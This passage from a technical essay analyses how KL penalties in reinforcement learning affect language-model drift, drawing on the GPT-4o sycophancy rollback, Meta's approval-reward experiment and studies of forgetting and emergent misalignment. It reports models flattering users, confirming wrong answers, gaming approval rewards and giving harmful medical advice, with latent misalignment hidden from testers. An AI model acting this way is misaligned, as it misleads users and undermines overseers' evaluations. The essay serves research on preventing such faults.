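
OpenAI trains each update on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

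OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which probably made the shift larger. On this account, the earlier protection came from a competing reward. A model can therefore become sycophantic even while one reward still opposes sycophancy, if other rewards favour it more strongly.

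The account is plausible but lacks detail. OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not describe the primary signal or publish the weights. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company similarly concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI's shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback. It also says the company already used thumbs ratings to shape its models, so the April update may have changed how it used them, or how heavily.

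Changes that look harmless alone can together make the rewards favour flattery. Suppose the rewards favour candour by 0.05, and each of three changes moves the margin by 0.02 towards flattery. Any two of them leave candour ahead by 0.01, but all three put flattery ahead by 0.01. A simpler possibility is that one change made the model more sycophantic by itself and still looked beneficial, because OpenAI wasn't measuring sycophancy before release.

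### A similar reward at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta experiment that added a reward for users' approval while keeping a KL penalty. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which Meta AI messages would receive a heart emoji, or "Love" reaction, from users. Only about 0.1 per cent of messages receive one. They then used this reward model, with rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a KL penalty towards the base model. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and the weight on Love was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

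In a live test, Love reactions rose by 9.7 per cent with the smaller weight and 28 per cent with the larger. Helpfulness scores fell more with the larger weight, while safety scores fell by similar amounts with both. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. When optimised too far, the model also learned to end with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which attracted Love reactions.

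The Love reward sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, since users rarely react warmly to them. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias. OpenAI says its primary reward signal similarly counteracted sycophancy.

Every run used a KL penalty, but the weight on approval still changed the model's manner and how much users liked it. The researchers did not compare penalty strengths, so we can't tell how much larger the change would have been without the penalty. A bubbly tone is also a milder fault than endorsing false beliefs.

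### What a stronger KL penalty might have done

If the April rewards favoured flattery, the incident doesn't contradict the view that a KL penalty preserves behaviour the reward ignores. Defenders of the penalty can also argue that a stronger penalty for moving away from a less sycophantic model would have limited the shift, whatever the reward favoured. The arithmetic supports this argument, but the size of the benefit depends on the reference policy.

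If the reference is the supervised fine-tuned model, it has not yet been trained on the primary reward. In the earlier example with two rewards, flattery was 10 per cent in the reference policy, 7 per cent with the original weights, and 20 per cent with the accuracy reward at half weight. Tripling β under the new weights would reduce flattery to about 13 per cent. Even a very large β would only return it to 10 per cent, because the accuracy reward produced the drop from 10 to 7.

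OpenAI could instead have used the previous release as the reference. In the same example, the update would then start from 7 per cent and end at 14 per cent with the original β, or 9 per cent with β tripled. But if the reference moved with each release, the stronger penalty would only slow the drift, and three updates with β tripled and the same rewards would also reach 14 per cent. This is a realistic concern because OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year.

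Rolling back to GG was equivalent to applying an infinitely strong penalty with GG as the reference. It removed the sycophancy that the April update had added, but it also removed any improvements the update had made and kept GG's own sycophancy. A moderate penalty would have produced a compromise between the two models, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how good that compromise could have been.

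It would help to know the KL coefficient and reference policy for the April run, if it had them, and the rate of sycophancy in the fine-tuned model, GG and the April model. The scores that each reward gave to answers agreeing with the user and answers correcting the user, on the same prompts, would test OpenAI's explanation directly. None of this information has been published.

A better test would train four models, combining the old or new reward weights with a small or large KL coefficient, and measure both sycophancy and the intended improvements. If the larger coefficient removed most of the added sycophancy under the new weights and kept most of the improvements, a global penalty would be a good remedy. If the improvements shrank along with the sycophancy, restoring the primary reward's weight would be the better choice. If sycophancy rose even on prompts where the combined reward favoured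 correcting the user, shared parameters would be a likely cause.

### Why testing did not stop the release

OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no deployment test for it. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Results mostly looked good on the standard offline tests, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and general chat.

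The company also ran A/B tests, in which a small share of users try a new version while others keep the old one. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the new model's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. These tests measured approval, which the new reward had also measured, so they were poorly suited to catching a fault that users enjoy. Reward scores and live tests can agree closely. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the Love reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live tests. Han and colleagues recommend using such scores to decide on releases only alongside separate checks for factuality, safety and helpfulness.

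Small tests can also miss harm to a small share of users. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, too few to affect an average rating.

After trying the April model, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that the model was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. OpenAI released the model anyway because the user data looked positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

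### Memory and personalisation

OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. Later studies found that memory clearly increased sycophancy in many models, though the size of the effect varied greatly and some models barely changed.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then asked five models about ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had blamed the person asking. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's past conversations, or with a short memory profile drawn from those conversations. The changes below are in percentage points.

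| Model | Sycophancy with no context | Change with past conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. Random conversations unrelated to the student also raised sycophancy by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini, so some of the effect may come from the length of the context alone.

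Bhattacharjee and colleagues used synthetic users to separate these causes. A profile that matched the user increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. A long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement, while personal conversation raised it by about 2 points even when it came from a different user. The profile also had less effect when a long conversation came between it and the question. At least for these models, the information about a person in the context therefore seems to matter more than the context's length.

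Assistants can store and retrieve memories in different ways. *PersistBench* (2026) cites evidence that commercial assistants usually add a fixed set of memories to the start of each conversation, much like the profiles in these experiments. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three separate memory systems and found that they may also increase sycophancy. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for a new kind of mistake that memory can create, in which an assistant confirms a false memory that it never stored.

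None of these studies tested ChatGPT's memory feature as it worked in April 2025, so they cannot establish how much it contributed to the incident. They do show a limit of KL penalties. If a profile makes the reference policy more agreeable, the trained policy can match the reference policy exactly, with zero KL divergence, and still flatter users more when memory is on.

In its first explanation, OpenAI promised more personalisation features so that users could control how ChatGPT behaves. These could help someone who asks for blunt criticism, but the findings above suggest that a profile describing the user's opinions could make ChatGPT more sycophantic.

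### Measuring and training against sycophancy since April

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, when training its next main model, the company also scored answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal.

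On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy (lower is better), the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the GPT-5 version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early live tests of the standard model, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75 per cent for paying users. These results are encouraging evidence for rewarding the desired behaviour directly, but GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and OpenAI does not report a version trained without the sycophancy score. If the same grader supplied both the reward and the test results, part of the improvement could also come from the model fitting that grader better.

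OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* later introduced test sets for sensitive conversations, including one on emotional reliance. But OpenAI still had a commercial incentive to seek users' approval. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 cold, and that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

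Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives more detail on where sycophancy occurs. It used an automatic classifier on about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their lives. The classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of them, but this average hides differences between conversations. The rate was 25 per cent in conversations about relationships and 38 per cent in those about spirituality. It was also higher when the user pushed back against Claude's answer, at 18 per cent compared with 9 per cent otherwise.

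The researchers then wrote synthetic relationship scenarios based on the kinds of pushback that had led to sycophantic answers. During training, Claude gave two answers to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written description of how Claude should behave. Opus 4.7, one of the models trained this way, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in tests on relationship advice. It also improved on other kinds of personal advice. Shared parameters may have contributed to this, but many other things changed between the two models, and Anthropic does not claim that the new data caused the improvements.

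The tests used real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, and which users had shared through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The new model had to continue from the earlier model's sycophantic replies as if they were its own, which made the test harder. But some of the earlier failures would have been chance, so choosing conversations because of those failures makes any later model look somewhat better by comparison. The size of the improvement in ordinary use is therefore uncertain.

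## Forgetting during reinforcement learning, with and without the penalty

Training a network on a new task can erode abilities it already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Two studies from late 2025 found that reinforcement learning causes much less of it than supervised fine-tuning. One also found that KL divergence from the starting model predicts how much a model forgets. This is the best evidence that a policy close to its reference keeps the behaviours the reward ignores. But one study trained its language models without a KL penalty, and in the other, removing the penalty usually made little difference, so something else was keeping the policies close.

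### New tasks and old skills

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained the language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. For each task, they trained some models by supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from other sources, and others with GRPO, which rewarded only success. They then tested the models' old abilities on six benchmarks, including MMLU (general knowledge), HumanEval (programming) and TruthfulQA. In a fourth experiment, they trained a robot-control model to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

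How much a model forgets depends on how hard it is trained, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. With reinforcement learning, the old scores stayed almost level as accuracy on the new task rose. Supervised fine-tuning also raised accuracy, but the old scores fell, most sharply in mathematics. Fine-tuning larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on chemistry gave the same trade-off.

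A model's benchmark score can fall because it lost an ability or only because its answer format changed, and InstructGPT's benchmark losses could have either cause. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means the same structure, similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

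### Where the figure of 0.96 comes from

The best predictor of forgetting that the researchers found was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task. Lambert quotes their R² of 0.96, meaning a fitted curve accounts for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, but that figure comes from a toy experiment with a small image network. The network first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits, where any digit of the right parity (odd or even) counted as correct. The researchers then trained it on the digits alone, under hundreds of settings, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. For the language models, R² was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

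The paper's KL measure puts the starting model first, the reverse of the usual penalty. In the toy experiment, KL in the usual direction predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93. Measures of how far the weights or internal activations had moved had an R² of only 0.34 to 0.58.

This result is relevant to drift through shared parameters because, if KL on the training prompts and drift on other prompts tend to rise together, limiting the KL may also limit the drift. To test whether staying close to the starting network prevents forgetting, the researchers calculated labels for the digits that always had the right parity and were otherwise as close as possible to that network's predictions. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So closeness to the starting network seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm, at least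 in a small network with two tasks.

Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why a large shift on a new task damages old skills. They also cite InstructGPT as evidence that KL regularisation reduces forgetting, although raising InstructGPT's KL coefficient a hundredfold did not fully restore the lost scores.

### Why a model's own samples keep it close

Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning the model learns from answers it has just written. Suppose a model solves a problem in 40 per cent of its attempts. One way to make it always succeed is to keep its correct solutions in their original proportions and discard the rest. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this policy has the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy of any that always succeeds, here −ln 0.4, or 0.92 nats. If a tenth of the original correct solutions began with a friendly remark, a tenth of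 the new policy's solutions will too.

Supervised fine-tuning can reach the same success rate with a much larger KL divergence from the original model. If it teaches the model to always use a style of solution that the original would have written once in 1,000 attempts, the divergence is at least ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that policy-gradient training, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, converges to the successful policy nearest to the starting model when the reward is either 0 or 1. At each step the model samples answers, and the update makes the successful ones more probable. Answers the model never samples get no boost, so training reweights what the model already does. The proof assumes a simpler class of policies than neural networks can represent, so it explains why they tend to stay near the starting model but doesn't guarantee that they will.

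An experiment on the chemistry task supports the explanation. Training only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, which also uses the wrong ones. SimPO, which compares fixed sets of good and bad answers, behaved much like supervised fine-tuning.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found in *Retaining by Doing* that the samples also need to be regenerated during training. They fine-tuned models on correct answers that the starting model had written. In theory this is the nearest target, yet a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on MMLU lost an average of 35 percentage points on other tasks. One plausible reason is that repeated training on a small, fixed sample teaches a model those particular answers. In tests with two Qwen models, there was little or no forgetting when new answers were generated before each pass through the data.

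Reinforcement learning preserves old skills even though its direction of KL penalises dropping a common behaviour only lightly. Chen and colleagues examined this in a simulation with bell curves. When the policy was a single curve, moving towards the new task meant leaving the old one, and reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than supervised fine-tuning. When the policy had separate curves for the old and new tasks, reinforcement learning moved the new one and left the old one largely intact, though it began to forget as the distance to the new task grew. Language models probably resemble this second case more closely.

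### Removing the explicit penalty

Chen and colleagues ran their main comparison with a KL coefficient of 0.05. They trained Llama and Qwen models on IFEval (following precise instructions), MMLU or Countdown (arithmetic puzzles). They measured forgetting as the average fall in accuracy on the two tasks not used for training, plus a mathematics benchmark and two safety benchmarks. The table gives results for the larger models in percentage points. Negative forgetting means that average accuracy improved.

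| Model and new task | Gain with supervised fine-tuning | Forgetting with supervised fine-tuning | Gain with GRPO | Forgetting with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
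| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues then repeated the GRPO runs with the KL coefficient set to zero. Gains and forgetting were similar to those in the runs with the penalty, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. They conclude that on-policy data, rather than the KL penalty, is the main reason reinforcement learning causes so little forgetting.

The conclusion is sound for these tasks, but the test is weaker evidence about whether a penalty can help when forgetting is serious. A penalty cannot reduce forgetting in a model that forgets nothing without it. The exception is also the row of the table where GRPO forgot most, so the penalty may matter more when training does cause drift. Chen and colleagues do not explain the exception, and they compared only two coefficients.

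*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found something similar for reward hacking. It varied the KL penalty and scored the results with a second, "gold" reward model that stood in for true quality. The paper reports that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty therefore had much the same effect as stopping training early, although this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

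KL predicts forgetting imperfectly, however. Across the runs of Chen and colleagues, the two had a correlation of 0.52, or a linear R² of about 0.27. One Llama model reached a KL of 71 on Countdown with GRPO and forgot nothing, while a Qwen model fine-tuned on its own MMLU answers lost 14 points at a KL of 3. Pooling such different tasks probably weakens the correlation, but the relationship is also inconsistent within tasks. For two smaller models on three tasks, Chen and colleagues report figures for fine-tuning on the model's own answers and on another model's. In four of these six comparisons, the run with the larger KL forgot less. GRPO had the smallest KL and the least forgetting in all six cases, so KL separated reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning well, even though it ranked the supervised runs poorly.

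### From skills to honesty and sycophancy

A reward for solving chemistry questions does not depend on how a model writes code or completes a story, so these studies test whether such behaviours drift because they share parameters with the trained task. The results suggest that training on a narrow task with a clear right answer need not do much damage to unrelated behaviour, including honesty on prompts unlike those in training.

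Sycophancy is different where the reward favours agreement, because on-policy training favours the nearest policy among those that earn the maximum reward. If a flattering answer scores 0.1 higher than a candid one, candid policies do not earn that maximum. If the log-odds of flattery rise steadily in an unpenalised run and the rate of flattery has gone from 10 to 45 per cent, training for twice as long would raise it to 86 per cent. The β of 0.05 in the worked example would hold it at 45 per cent. The explicit penalty therefore adds a lasting limit that on-policy sampling does not provide.

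Even a reward for correct answers can discourage a model from honestly answering "I don't know". Both studies gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so "I don't know" scores 0, while a guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right scores 0.2 on average. Of the policies that always answer the training questions correctly, the one closest to the original model never answers "I don't know" to them, and the guessing could spread to other questions. Neither study reports how often its models gave answers like "I don't know".

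Penalising wrong answers creates the opposite risk, that the model stops answering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that the usual KL penalty is often too weak to prevent this, because the coefficients typical of RLHF (0.001 to 0.05) fall below the critical value under realistic assumptions. As the model gets close to never answering, the gradients from the reward and the penalty shrink by the same factor, so neither does much to make it answer again.

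The direction of the KL penalty makes a large difference. Suppose a model initially answers 90 per cent of questions, and answering scores 0.5 less than abstaining. With β at 0.05, the ideal policy under the usual penalty, KL(policy‖reference), answers 0.04 per cent of the time. Under the reverse, KL(reference‖policy), it answers about 9 per cent of the time. As β falls, the answering rate shrinks exponentially under the usual penalty but only in proportion to β under the reverse.

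Averages over benchmarks can hide a change in behaviour. Chen and colleagues average five benchmarks, so a 15-point fall on one safety benchmark would appear as 3 points of forgetting, and gains on the others could cancel it. Shenfeld and colleagues average TruthfulQA with five other benchmarks, so a 12-point fall on it alone would lower the average by 2 points.

Chen and colleagues compared their models' answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval, the closest test of ordinary conversation. The Llama 8B model won 41.6 per cent of comparisons before training, between 41.2 and 43.1 per cent after reinforcement learning on the three tasks, and between 0 and 23.5 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning preserved general chat ability, but a model could become more agreeable without winning fewer comparisons.

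### Recipes without a reference penalty in 2026

Several developers have stopped using a KL penalty to keep their models close to a reference policy during reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, Zhipu AI removed the penalty for GLM-5, its 744-billion-parameter model, "to accelerate RL improvement". He reports that Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy.

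Lambert also worked on TMax, a recipe for training terminal agents. Its developers found that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes runs that often collapsed after 300 steps. A major cause was a mismatch between the system that generates answers and the system that computes updates. The two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and the answers may come from a version of the model that is several updates old. These errors can build up over the many turns of a long task. Lambert says that training was stable in tasks with fewer than five assistant turns and became less stable beyond ten.

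The TMax team used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, sampled more answers per task and improved the environments in which the agent ran its commands. Reducing noise from those environments could allow a run that would otherwise collapse at 300 steps to train smoothly to 1,000. These measures address training failures directly, so developers may see little reason to add a reference penalty as well.

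Dropping the penalty did not damage the related skills the team tested. With the same tools available, the nine-billion-parameter model improved from 46 to 55 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, and from 72 to 93 per cent on AIME mathematics problems. These results fit the findings on forgetting, but both benchmarks test the kind of problem-solving that the training encouraged.

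Lambert argues more broadly that automatic correctness checks are much harder to exploit than learned reward models, so a KL penalty is less necessary. This argument is reasonable for performance on the task itself, but weaker for behaviours such as admitting ignorance, which an accurate checker may still discourage.

### Limits on each update

Recipes without a reference penalty still restrict how fast the policy moves. PPO compares each token's probability under the policy in training with its probability under the policy that sampled it. If a token belongs to a successful answer and its probability has already risen by more than a set fraction, say 20 per cent, it stops contributing to the update. A similar rule applies when a token in a poor answer has become much less probable.

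TMax uses a variant called DPPO, proposed in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). DPPO decides which tokens to ignore ("mask") by estimating how far the probability distribution has moved, rather than by using the probability ratio, which fluctuates widely for rare tokens. A rise from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent triples a token's probability but shifts the distribution very little, so DPPO would allow it where PPO would not. A fall from 90 to 75 per cent stays within PPO's 20 per cent limit but shifts the distribution by 15 points, so DPPO might block it. This rule makes sense for stable learning, but it also lets a rare bad habit grow more in a single update.

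Both methods measure change from the policy that produced the latest samples, which keeps changing. A token whose probability rises by 20 per cent in each batch goes from 1 to 95 per cent in 25 batches without breaking the limit. A penalty towards a fixed reference would measure the whole change, about 4.2 nats, and keep pulling the probability back. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) points out that DPPO provides no corrective signal once a token has passed the limit. Its own method, DRPO, adds one, but it corrects towards the recent sampling policy rather than the original model.

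Slower updates may still give some indirect protection. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that PPO's limit on each update made the KL from the initial policy grow much more slowly. It also seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, for reasons the researchers could not explain. But slowing a change does not stop it if training continues to reward it.

Some developers protect earlier abilities in other ways. *GLM-5* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in successive stages, for reasoning, agent tasks and then general use, with "on-policy cross-stage distillation" to prevent catastrophic forgetting. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for them. As Lambert shows, this minimises KL in the same direction as the RLHF penalty, with the teacher as the reference. If the teachers are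 checkpoints from earlier stages, as the name suggests, GLM-5's developers removed the anchor from the reward but kept a form of it elsewhere in training. Such an anchor could also preserve honesty or resistance to flattery, if the teacher has those qualities and the distillation prompts bring them out.

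## Applying the KL penalty to chosen prompts

Since a KL penalty acts directly only on the prompts where training computes it, a developer can choose those prompts to suit the behaviour worth keeping, which gives a targeted KL penalty. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (July 2025), in *Selective Generalization*, tested this with a small set of examples of good behaviour, which they call alignment data, while training models on a different task. Training minimised

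loss on the task data + β × KL from the starting model on the alignment data

One experiment was on sycophancy and another was on harmful medical advice. Both used supervised fine-tuning, so they are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, which usually disturbs untrained behaviour less.

### Sycophancy learned from correct answers

For the sycophancy experiment, the researchers trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers, which is the largest number that divides both exactly. In some examples the user asked for the GCD, and in others the user proposed an answer and asked the model to confirm it. The proposed answer was always correct, so those examples contained only confirmations.

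The model got better at GCDs and also at finding remainders, which GCD calculations use but which did not appear in the data. It also became more likely to confirm wrong answers. Azarbal and colleagues counted a confirmation as sycophantic only if the model answered correctly when asked the question plainly, so ignorance doesn't explain the change. Sycophancy rose on questions about GCDs, other mathematics, capital cities and medicine, and it rose most in mathematics.

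The training data neither encouraged nor discouraged confirming a wrong answer, because no user ever proposed one, so the change came through shared weights.

A made-up model with two adjustable numbers shows how this can happen. Let a be the tendency to confirm any proposed answer, and b an extra tendency to confirm correct ones. The log-odds of confirming are a + b for a correct answer and a for a wrong one. Training on correct answers raises a + b, and gradient descent changes a and b by equal amounts because both affect the sum equally. If the sum rises by 4, a rises by 2, so a model that confirmed 10 per cent of wrong answers before training confirms 45 per cent afterwards.

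This would barely increase a KL penalty on the training prompts. If the model originally confirmed 90 per cent of correct answers, it now confirms 99.8 per cent, a KL of about 0.1 nats. The KL on prompts with wrong answers is 0.41 nats, but the penalty doesn't include those prompts. A larger β would limit a and b together, so sycophancy would fall only as fast as learning did. A penalty on prompts with wrong answers would keep a from changing while still letting b rise.

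### Seven ways to use a little alignment data

Azarbal and colleagues kept the alignment data scarce to make the test realistic. It was less than a quarter the size of the task data and did not cover every situation where bad behaviour might appear. In the GCD experiment, it consisted of corrections to users who named the wrong capital city.

Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in models that were trained to write insecure code and also began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In the medical experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to prevent this effect on other subjects. Their alignment data was about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. A language model graded the trained model's answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted answers scoring below 80 as misaligned because the original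 model never scored below 80.

They plotted how well each method learned the task against how well it preserved good behaviour elsewhere.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data mixing | Trains on the alignment data alongside the task | Medical: no improvement, unless the alignment data had extra weight, which weakened task learning |
| KL penalty | Penalises divergence from the starting model on the alignment data | Medical: one of the two best; GCD: promising |
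| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Trains on pairs of better and worse answers | Medical: one of the two best |
| Representation constraint | Keeps internal activations on the alignment data close to the starting model's | GCD: promising |
| Gradient projection | Removes the part of each task update that lies along the alignment data's gradient | GCD: best |
| Safe LoRA | Restricts weight changes to directions associated with earlier safety training | Poor in both |
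| O-LoRA | Learns the task and the alignment data in separate sets of weight changes | Poor in both |

Simple mixing made general behaviour slightly worse in the medical experiment. DPO had the advantage of seeing bad answers as well as good ones, although the researchers kept the number of samples equal. No method avoided the trade-off entirely, but longer training with the KL penalty reduced it.

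The medical results varied little from run to run, but the GCD results varied a lot across six random seeds, even with no protection, so gradient projection's lead over the KL penalty is uncertain. Safe LoRA may have failed on sycophancy because its directions come from training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and that training may itself have encouraged agreement.

### Why the KL penalty beat data mixing

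A reader of the post was surprised by the gap between the KL penalty and mixing. The reader argued that if the starting model had written the answers in the alignment data, the penalty would amount to increasing that data's share of the mix. One of the researchers replied that the answers came from elsewhere, so mixing taught the model the particular patterns of that dataset, while the KL penalty kept it consistent with its original behaviour. Some of the answers were also poor, and had only been better than a rejected alternative. The researcher agreed that the experiment was worth repeating with the starting model's own answers.

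Training on the reference policy's own answers minimises KL(reference ‖ trained), so the reader's argument is correct for that form of the KL. The two methods could still differ with only a few hundred examples, because a written answer supplies one token at each position, whereas the KL compares the two policies' probabilities for every possible token. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives this reason for preferring a KL penalty on safety data to training on refusals.

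Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tried mixing in the model's own answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four harmful datasets, adding 5 per cent harmless examples to each. With the medical data, misaligned answers to general questions fell from 19.8 per cent to 4.4 per cent when the added answers came from an existing dataset, and to 4.9 per cent when the starting model had written them. With the other three datasets, the two versions differed by at most one percentage point. The model's own answers mainly helped a larger, 32-billion-parameter model stay coherent. The source of the answers may therefore explain less of the gap than the exchange suggested.

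Mixing also worked much better for Kaczér and colleagues than for Azarbal and colleagues, although 5 per cent of their training data was only about 270 examples. The variety of the mixed-in data may be part of the reason, since Azarbal and colleagues also got better results with a more diverse safety dataset. Kaczér and colleagues also used a looser standard, counting a coherent answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30. An answer scoring 60 would have passed in their study and failed in the other.

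### Keeping bad advice inside medicine

Azarbal and colleagues cite an independent result that agrees with theirs, from *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a 2025 research update led by Anna Soligo and Ed Turner. In that work, a model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones.

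Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not separate bad medical advice from general misalignment. The model was still generally misaligned when bad medical advice made up a sixth of the data. At a dilution of 1 to 12 the general misalignment disappeared, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time. Soligo and Turner next tried a KL penalty on examples of advice about other subjects, such as finance. This model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and gave no misaligned answers to general questions.

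When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the model became generally misaligned again. General misalignment fitted the medical data better and needed smaller weight changes, so training kept pushing the model towards it. The two-number model above is too optimistic here because it assumes a selective habit is as easy to learn as a general one.

A weak penalty could also hide the problem. With smaller coefficients, some models gave no misaligned answers until the researchers scaled up the weight changes from training. These models had learned the general tendency, and the penalty had kept it too weak to show. Larger coefficients avoided this, but a developer who tested only the models' answers could not have distinguished the two cases.

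### How far the protection spreads

In the GCD experiment, only alignment data about GCDs prevented sycophancy about GCDs. A model may therefore become sycophantic on subjects that its developers didn't think to include in the alignment data.

Adding a third number to the made-up model can explain the pattern. Let c be a tendency to confirm any proposed answer in mathematics, so the log-odds are a + b + c for a correct GCD and a + c for a wrong one. With no penalty, a rise of 4 on correct GCDs is split equally among the three numbers. Confirmation of wrong answers goes from 10 to 30 per cent on capital cities and to 62 per cent on GCDs. A strong penalty on capital-city prompts holds a fixed, so the rise is split between b and c. Confirmation of wrong answers stays at 10 per cent on capital cities but still rises to 45 per cent on GCDs.

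Azarbal and colleagues studied the same limit in a toy task. They taught a Gemma model to assign a colour to a point according to its position and a trigger word from one of seven categories, such as foods or animals. They then retrained it with different colours for positive emotions only, and its accuracy on all other categories fell from 100 per cent to zero. Adding examples with a single word from another category restored the right colours for that word, but mostly not for other words in its category. Random strings were an exception, as adding one string recovered much of the accuracy on the others. With five words, the recovery often spread to other categories. It was slowest for negative emotions, the category closest in meaning to positive emotions.

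The toy task used data mixing, so protection from a KL penalty might spread further. Still, the toy task suggests that behaviour close to the new task is the hardest to protect, which fits the GCD result. Soligo and Turner's results are more encouraging, because their penalty on advice about particular subjects also protected answers to general questions.

A KL penalty can cover a wide range of chosen prompts without much work, because it compares the model with its reference and nobody has to write ideal answers. For one of its baselines, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) computed the penalty on about 1,000 general instruction-following examples that showed neither the trait the training was meant to teach nor the one it was meant to prevent.

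### What a penalty on all the training data costs

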